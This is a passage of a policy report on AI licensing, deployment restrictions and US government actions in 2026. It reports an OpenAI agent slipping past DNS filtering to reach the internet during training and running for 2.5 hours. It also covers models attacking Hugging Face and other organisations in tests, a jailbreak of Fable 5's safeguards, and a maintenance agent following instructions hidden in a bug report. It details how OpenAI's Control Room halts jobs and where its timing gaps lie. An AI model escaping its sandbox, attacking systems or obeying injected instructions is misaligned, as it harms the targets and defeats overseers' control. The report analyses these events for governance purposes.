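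The regulator may not know what to test for. Economists speak of "Knightian uncertainty" when people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. With AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the period before the 2008 crisis, when regulators' stress tests of financial institutions didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone imagines a terrible outcome.

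They conclude that the conditions for approval might not exist yet, but stress that this could change. The FDA started with much weaker powers. From 1906 it could act against dangerous drugs already on sale, but it couldn't review drugs before they went on sale until 1938, or demand proof that they worked until 1962. It also learned to use early signs, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

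AI testing has made some progress of this kind since 2024. A model's result on Zero Energy is a reasonable early sign of whether it could attack real companies, so a regulator could write a fairly clear requirement about hacking, though not yet about hidden aims. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that waiting for better measures is also risky, because a country may not recover from the worst kind of accident in time to learn from it.

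### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. With a stricter test, it usually approves fewer dangerous models but holds back more safe ones. In a hypothetical example, a regulator receives 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its standard test catches 8 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones. A stricter test catches 9 but wrongly flags 57.

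| Result | Standard test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 8 | 9 |
| Dangerous models approved | 2 | 1 |
| Safe models delayed | 19 | 57 |
| Safe models approved | 171 | 133 |

The stricter test stops one more dangerous model and delays 38 more safe ones. It is worthwhile if releasing the dangerous model would do more harm than the 38 delays, which would cost $760 million at $20 million each. A model that gives some users bad tax advice would probably do less damage than that, while one that helps criminals shut down hospitals across a country could do far more. The regulator should therefore use the stricter test for dangers like the hospital attacks, but not for dangers like bad tax advice.

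The answer also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one of the 200 were dangerous, the stricter test would delay about 40 more safe models and raise the chance of catching the dangerous one by ten percentage points. That is about 400 safe models delayed for each extra dangerous one caught.

Even with the standard test, 19 of the 27 blocked models are safe. Most developers who complained about a refusal would be right, which could put the regulator under heavy political pressure. The regulator could reduce the harm from wrongful refusals by promptly giving blocked models a second review with more thorough tests. How quickly it can review models depends partly on its experience and resources. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency approved more drugs.

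A real regulator wouldn't know these percentages. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If a regulator received ten applications a year and 5% of the models were dangerous, it would see a dangerous one about every two years. It would need decades to learn from experience whether its test caught 80% of them or 90%. It could learn faster by building models with hidden dangerous abilities, such as password-locked ones, and counting how many the test catches. The result would only be an estimate, because real dangers may be harder to find than planted ones.

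### Capture, expertise and speed

Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. In 2014, for example, Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one of the agency's requirements, and during certification the company concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the fraud. Regulators can also come to depend on industry money. Industry fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion in the FDA's 2024 budget for the safety of medical products.

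Repeating tests in secret and protecting whistleblowers would make regulatory capture harder but not impossible. A regulator can reasonably ask for less evidence from a firm it knows well, so quick approvals for large companies don't prove capture. Without licensing, developers alone would decide whether to release their systems, so the industry would have even more influence.

A shortage of experts may be harder to fix. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff, while only about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI work for the government. *Certified Safe* argues that a frontier regulator would handle few applications at a time and could bring in academics for particular projects. It also suggests letting trusted developers run some of the tests. The regulator would then need fewer staff, but developers would have more chances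 to mislead it, as happened in the certification of the 737 MAX.

Rules can also fall out of date. In the United States, an important new regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 60 days open to public comment, then up to another 90 days in review. These steps can take as much as eight months, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer comments. Mark and Scher note that Congress could shorten the process or exempt an AI regulator from parts of it. Congress would have to act anyway, because the Supreme Court has ruled that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic importance, and in 2025 no agency had that authority over frontier models.

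The compute threshold would need constant revision too. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After four years, a developer could use about 1.6 × 10^24 operations to match a model that once took 10^26, and would not need a licence. Lowering the threshold would keep such models covered, but it would also cover many small companies. *Certified Safe* suggests several thresholds, with simple reporting at the bottom and full certification at the top. That seems better than a single threshold, although it still leaves out inference compute.

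### Can a government license speech?

China already has a system that resembles licensing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of public-facing services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Unlike *Certified Safe*, the rules don't cover internal deployment, because they apply only to systems offered to the public.

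The Chinese rules cover political content as well as safety, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". Mark and Scher give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which suggests another topic when users bring up the Tiananmen Square protests. China's system shows that a government can impose checks on public chatbots, but passing a check on political content is little evidence of whether a model can break into a company's network. The case also shows why Americans might fear AI licensing, since a government that can refuse a release can use that power to control what a model outputs.

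The US First Amendment protects speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that stop speech before it happens. It isn't certain that the amendment covers AI models, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which only give instructions to a machine. They expect the amendment to protect a model's output when a person uses the model to express something.

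If models are protected as speech, a licence would probably count as an "administrative" prior restraint, which can be lawful. The law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A court might waive these safeguards for a rule unrelated to the content of speech.

Two of these safeguards conflict with other parts of the design. Clear standards are hard to combine with the broad principles that *Certified Safe* recommends for the early years, while regulators are still learning. Requiring the government to justify a refusal also seems to reverse the burden of proof. A law could avoid this by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the regulator to explain which requirement the model failed. That would work well for a model that had broken into a test network, but less well when the evidence left the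 regulator unsure, which is when the burden of proof matters most.

What the test covers also affects how a court would review it. A ban on models that seize control of computers is mainly about conduct, but a ban on models that explain how to make a biological weapon concerns text, so a court might ask whether it serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States.

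They are less confident about rules against loss of control, because some judges may find that risk too speculative. The incidents disclosed in 2026, in which models attacked real organisations during tests, make the risk easier to demonstrate. A US licence would therefore be easiest to defend in court if it covered only a few severe dangers and did not regulate political opinions.

### Does the maintenance agent need a licence?

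Under *Certified Safe*, the frontier developer would need a certificate for the model behind the insurer's maintenance agent. The small software firm and the insurer would not need one, because the scheme covers models and not the products other companies build with them, so the regulator would not review whether the agent should be able to email strangers.

Licensing every agent would close that gap, but it would produce more applications than a regulator could examine properly. If 20,000 companies each ran ten agents and changed each one once a month, they would submit 2.4 million applications a year. A regulator with 1,400 staff would have to decide about seven per person every working day.

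Updates raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a developer retrains its model slightly to block a new jailbreak, *Certified Safe* would have the developer notify the regulator and perhaps repeat a sample of the tests while customers keep using the model. That is sensible, because the jailbreak would keep working during a long review. A much more capable model should need a new certificate, even if the developer calls it an update. Approval of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have been poor evidence about the safety of GPT-6 Astra.

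Connecting an agent to an insurer's customer database could raise the risk more than a small change to the agent's model would, but a certificate tied to the model's weights would remain valid.

Licensing the model and setting standing rules for deployers would be more practical. One rule could require human approval before any agent that can read customer records sends email outside the company. Another could require new tests whenever an agent gains access to sensitive data or permission to take an irreversible action. The software firm could then replace an outdated library without asking permission. But it would have to repeat its 300 tests with hidden instructions before connecting the customer database, and keep the results for an inspector.

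## What can restrictions on deployment prevent, and can they be reversed?

The narrower licences in *Certified Safe* are deployment restrictions, but developers often impose such limits without a licensing law. A developer or a government can also add restrictions after release if a system turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing. Most restrictions are easy to lift or tighten, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

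### The main restrictions

| Restriction | Who applies it | What it can prevent | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to selected users | Developer, or a regulator as a condition of a licence | Criminals getting a new ability before defenders have prepared | The developer admits more users |
| Identity checks | Developer or cloud company | Anonymous misuse, and banned users returning under new names | The user passes the check |
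| Limits by country | Government or developer | Use by hostile states and by criminals beyond the reach of the law | The government or developer changes the list |
| Bans on particular uses | Lawmakers, regulators, or developers through their terms of service | Harm in one setting, whichever model causes it | Whoever made the rule changes it |
| Removal of a dangerous ability | Developer, during training | Misuse by anyone, including people who evade every other restriction | Someone trains the ability back in |
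| Limits on internal deployment | Developer | Accidents, leaks and sabotage inside the company | The developer finishes its tests and strengthens its controls |
| Orders to halt or withdraw | Developer, or a government with the legal power | Further harm from a system already running | Whoever gave the order accepts the repair |

Both companies and governments restricted deployment in 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos and the United States put export controls on Anthropic's models. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI. For example, employers may not use it to infer their staff's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

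Restrictions on users work only as well as the checks that enforce them. A customer can hide their location by routing traffic through another country, and a criminal can use someone else's access. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a bug report and an insurer's maintenance agent follows it. An identity check on the small software firm behind the agent would not prevent this, because the stranger has used a frontier model without opening an account.

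### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, looks for problems, and then widens access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages, with a review before a model moves to the next one. During research, the model works in a sealed environment without live internet access. Employees then use it while the company monitors its behaviour, and outside customers get it last.

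Anthropic has recently held models back at two of these points. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, weren't good enough for more capable models.

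Releasing a model to a small group first limits the damage from a fault and gives the developer time to repair it. But the group may not resemble later users. A thousand trusted security researchers will find plenty of faults, but how they use the model is poor evidence of what criminals would try.

The company that profits from the release usually decides whether to move to the next stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the recommendation.

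### Withdrawing a model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how developers could respond when a released model proves dangerous. It draws on the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. The options range from restricting particular users to shutting the model down, so a developer can match its response to the danger.

Suppose a frontier developer learns that its newest model often follows instructions hidden in documents. The developer would first find out which customers the fault affects. It could then stop the model from using outside tools, move those customers to the previous model, or withdraw the new one. After retraining the model, the developer would test it on the documents that had triggered the fault, then restore access for a few customers and later for everyone.

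If the developer cuts off the insurer's access to the model while the maintenance agent is installing an update, the claims server may be left with a partly installed library. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers settle in advance, with the companies that build on their models, which corrections they may make. The software firm could then prepare a fallback, such as an older model that can undo the update, and keep an engineer on call. Fallbacks also make withdrawal more likely, because a developer will hesitate to switch off a model if thousands of businesses would stop working.

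### OpenAI's September pause and the 35-second stop

On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent was training on search tasks and should have seen only a stored copy of the web. It reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

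OpenAI noticed the agent quickly but was slow to stop it. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Yet *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours.

OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system to look for others. The pause ended on October 1. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running throughout because the pause covered only internal research. This was the company's second pause in three months, and it expects to need more (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents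 probed US government sites*).

The company has since described a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Monitoring software checks a model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or, if the risk is high enough, pauses the job itself.
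2. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because that software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, every job it covers loses permission by default, so nobody can keep an agent running by disabling the switch. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company's public services have separate means of taking a model offline.

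An agent that acts every five seconds takes about 1,800 actions in two and a half hours, but only seven in 35 seconds. Stopping it within 35 seconds would interrupt a hacking attempt that takes hours, but it would not prevent the maintenance agent's password leak, which takes three actions, or 15 seconds. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or the monitoring software has decided to stop the job. Fortune (2026) reports that, under procedures OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring tools have 30 minutes to raise an alert, and staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At worst, an agent could act for an hour, or take about 720 actions, before the 35 seconds started. A regulator that wanted to rely on such a system could test it by ordering a halt without warning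 and timing the whole response.

### What can one company achieve by holding back?

On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay at a much earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. The delay doesn't affect models that customers already use.

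The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the January run will probably start from a better design than the November run would have.

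Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that a law might start with 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay those milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate because he thinks the company should stop altogether.

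These projections are uncertain, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown. They also measure only part of the pretraining delay's purpose. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. The public can't yet judge whether Anthropic will use the time that way.

A company that holds back alone also risks losing its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic withheld a model that could attack company networks, a criminal might therefore have to wait only a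 few months for a similar model from a rival.

But one company's restraint can fully prevent accidents caused by its own models. An OpenAI agent that isn't running can't break out of its training environment, regardless of what Google does. This is a good reason to welcome OpenAI's pause, even though the pause didn't slow its competitors.

Amodei also hopes to influence other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy requires it to stay near the front, which also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger. The commercial penalty for pausing a release may be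 smaller than companies fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company has really slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and switched its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. The outside evaluators who now have employee-like access at Anthropic, including METR, could perhaps answer that. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding for itself when to slow down.

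AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The public would then often get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, which reverses the usual order. Auditors could check compliance, but they would have to decide which work counts as AI research, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute those decisions. The US government seems unlikely to impose such a rule soon. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

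### Why can't anyone recall published weights?

Control Room stops a job by refusing its next request, but a downloaded model sends no requests to its developer. It runs on the user's computer, where the user can remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their plan for this reason. A government could order websites to stop offering the weights and companies to stop using them, but people who already had copies could keep them and pass them on.

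Developers can still try to remove a dangerous ability before they publish a model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. As The Next Web reported that month in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

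The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reduced the model's lead over its predecessor by only about a sixth, from 57.5 percentage points to 48. Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep.

People can also restore some of what Moonshot removed. They can train the published model further on cyberattack material, much of which is public, or give it a hacking manual to read while it works. The drop to 81% doesn't show how difficult either would be. A regulator should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do after someone has tried to restore the ability, and give little weight to how far its score fell.

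According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Moonshot made the weights public on November 4. It therefore had 12 days after the release in which it could still have changed its mind. A longer gap before publishing the weights, such as six months of access over the internet, would give testers and ordinary users time to find dangers while the developer could still switch the model off. Researchers and small companies that want to run the model themselves would lose only time by waiting, whereas the developer could not undo a mistaken publication.

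### When defenders need the same tools

A model that finds security flaws helps both the criminals who exploit them and the engineers who fix them, so withholding it can make some people less safe. *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, from the investor news service SentiSense, says that researchers reported losing the access they had through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Defenders may then turn to another company's model. When OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to a headline carried by Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

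Suppose a new hacking model would save each honest user $2,000 by finding flaws early, but one applicant in 10,000 is a criminal who would do $50 million of damage with it. The expected damage is $5,000 per applicant, which is more than the saving, so the developer should hold the model back. If an identity check turned away 80% of the criminals, the expected damage would fall to $1,000, and the developer should release the model to everyone who passed.

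The answer changes again if criminals can already download a model that is nearly as good. If they could do 90% of the damage with an open-weight model, withholding the new one would prevent only $500 of damage per applicant and cost honest users $2,000. Each capable open-weight release therefore weakens the case for restricting other models of similar ability, though not the case for restricting a much stronger model.

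Nobody knows the real figures, but a developer can improve the balance by giving access first to the people who maintain widely used software, because one repair from them protects everyone who installs it. Even without using the hacking model, the insurer would benefit when its maintenance agent installed the repaired libraries.

### Banning a use or banning a model

Suppose agents built on one frontier model install faulty updates at several insurers, and the insurers' claims systems go down for two days. The regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model. The small software firm would then connect its maintenance agent to a different model, perhaps within a day. The agent would have the same permissions as before, and the new model might make the same mistake.

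The regulator could instead ban the use, forbidding any AI agent from installing software on a live claims server. The ban would cover the replacement model and every later update to it, a small model far below any compute threshold, and an open-weight model running on the insurer's own machines. Moonshot couldn't switch off a copy of Kimi on those machines, but an inspector could visit the insurer, read its logs and fine the company.

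Criminals would ignore a ban on particular uses of a model. If the model could break into company networks, only withdrawing it would protect the criminals' targets, and that would work only if the developer hadn't published the weights. Enforcing a ban on particular uses also takes more inspectors than regulating developers, because there are thousands of deployers and only a few frontier developers.

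The regulator would also have to word the ban carefully. An agent that can't install software on the claims server might still be able to change the server's settings, which could take the server down just as easily. If the ban covered every change, an urgent security repair at night would have to wait until the insurer woke an engineer.

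## What happened when the United States reviewed and restricted models in 2026?

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after releasing them. That year the government also tested models before release and influenced which companies got first access to one of OpenAI's models. Congress had passed no law designed for these actions, so officials relied on voluntary agreements, export rules and requests.

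### From a limited release to an executive order

In April, Anthropic voluntarily limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials and prompted the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures. The restriction gave defenders little extra time. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

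On May 5, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. A source told Axios that CAISI soon had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its own order.

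That order nearly failed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe how the White House cancelled a May signing ceremony with about three hours' notice, after its former AI adviser David Sacks telephoned the president. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing. The draft allowed 90 days for review before release. Developers had recently released six models in three months, so at that rate officials would have had about six under review at any time. The final order cut the period to 30 days, which would reduce the number to about two.

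President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Three provisions in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) matter most here:

- The government develops a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.
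- Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Formally, the evaluation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. The clause against licensing limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

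### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted cyber defenders.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality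 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

If the small software firm had just moved the insurer's maintenance agent to Fable 5, the agent would have lost its model on a Friday evening. The firm could have switched back to Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

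If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal kept nothing new from attackers. But the company had a great deal of money at stake. The code itself is also a weaker argument for the government's concern than the fact that only safeguards separated Fable 5's users from the hacking ability of Mythos 5. Even a minor failure of those safeguards was a reason to ask whether a worse one was possible. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also said Anthropic hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

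Other explanations soon appeared. Ground News' *Claude Explains Why "Claude Fable 5 Is Currently Unavailable"* relays a Washington Post report that the White House had security concerns about 50 existing users and 111 planned ones. It also relays a WIRED report that officials wanted safeguards nobody could get around, which security experts consider impossible. Outsiders couldn't tell which of these problems Anthropic had to solve.

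### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, as Just Security explains. Extending them to AI models was unprecedented, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

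Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if these provisions cover the models, using one over the internet may not be an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the actual technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the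 source code from it.

Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay finds the reply weak, because sharing object code doesn't become a controlled release merely because someone could reconstruct the program from it. That seems right for the hundreds of millions of ordinary customers who had access to Fable 5. The letter had a firmer legal basis for the few Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology.

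A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

### How access returned

Anthropic's executives negotiated with Lutnick in private, according to Fortune (2026), and access came back in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

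Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new misuse classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why the model had to come off the market. CAISI may have meant only that they were strong compared with other companies' safeguards, in which case they could still have been too weak for a model this capable.

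The dispute exposed a gap in evaluation, because nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up. It is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. The government might have disputed that score, but a scale agreed in advance would at least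 have made the point of disagreement clear.

### How the restrictions reached OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

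OpenAI complied and released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and shouldn't become the long-term default.

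CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The full release followed on July 9, after 13 days. When news reports described this as a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes the official as adding that release decisions are entirely up to the companies.

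The comparison with Mythos was fair, since GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill in OpenAI's own results. But Sol was still well short of being able to break into anything. OpenAI judged it to be below its "Critical" threshold, and it later failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy network. A short delay for more testing was a defensible response to a model with these abilities, but choosing its customers one by one was harder to justify, at least without published reasons.

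### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework Trump ordered was ready by its August 1 deadline. The White House presented it to selected companies three days later but didn't publish it. The executive order classifies the hacking benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government didn't have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

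Companies had commented on a draft of the framework, but they could not scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting and now rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework has no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release, a surprising omission so soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing.

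People who attended the briefings told Axios that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either "state of the art" or "national security risk" (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). A company outside the meetings would therefore struggle to tell whether its next model qualified, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that such companies would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

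Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary review, though officials told companies they were considering extending it to these models. The exemption covers models that a government can't recall, including most of the leading Chinese ones. A former White House adviser warns in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that this could give Chinese open models a boost. Extending the review to them would change little, however, unless their developers agreed to submit them, and those developers have little reason to seek Washington's goodwill.

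*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished as of October 13, and that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers or whether companies may share models with other governments. Sharing matters to the UK's AISI, which depends on early access.

### The September accord

On September 29, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI and Amazon's researchers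 prompted the June restriction.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the results of the meeting, which the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

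These five commitments are easy to check, which is an improvement on September. But they set no date for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on December 30. They also don't specify what auditors may see and publish, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much these terms matter.

### Cooperation or licensing?

| Step | What the government did | Could a company lawfully refuse? |
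|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May 5 | Tested models before and after release | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Offered a review of up to 30 days | Yes |
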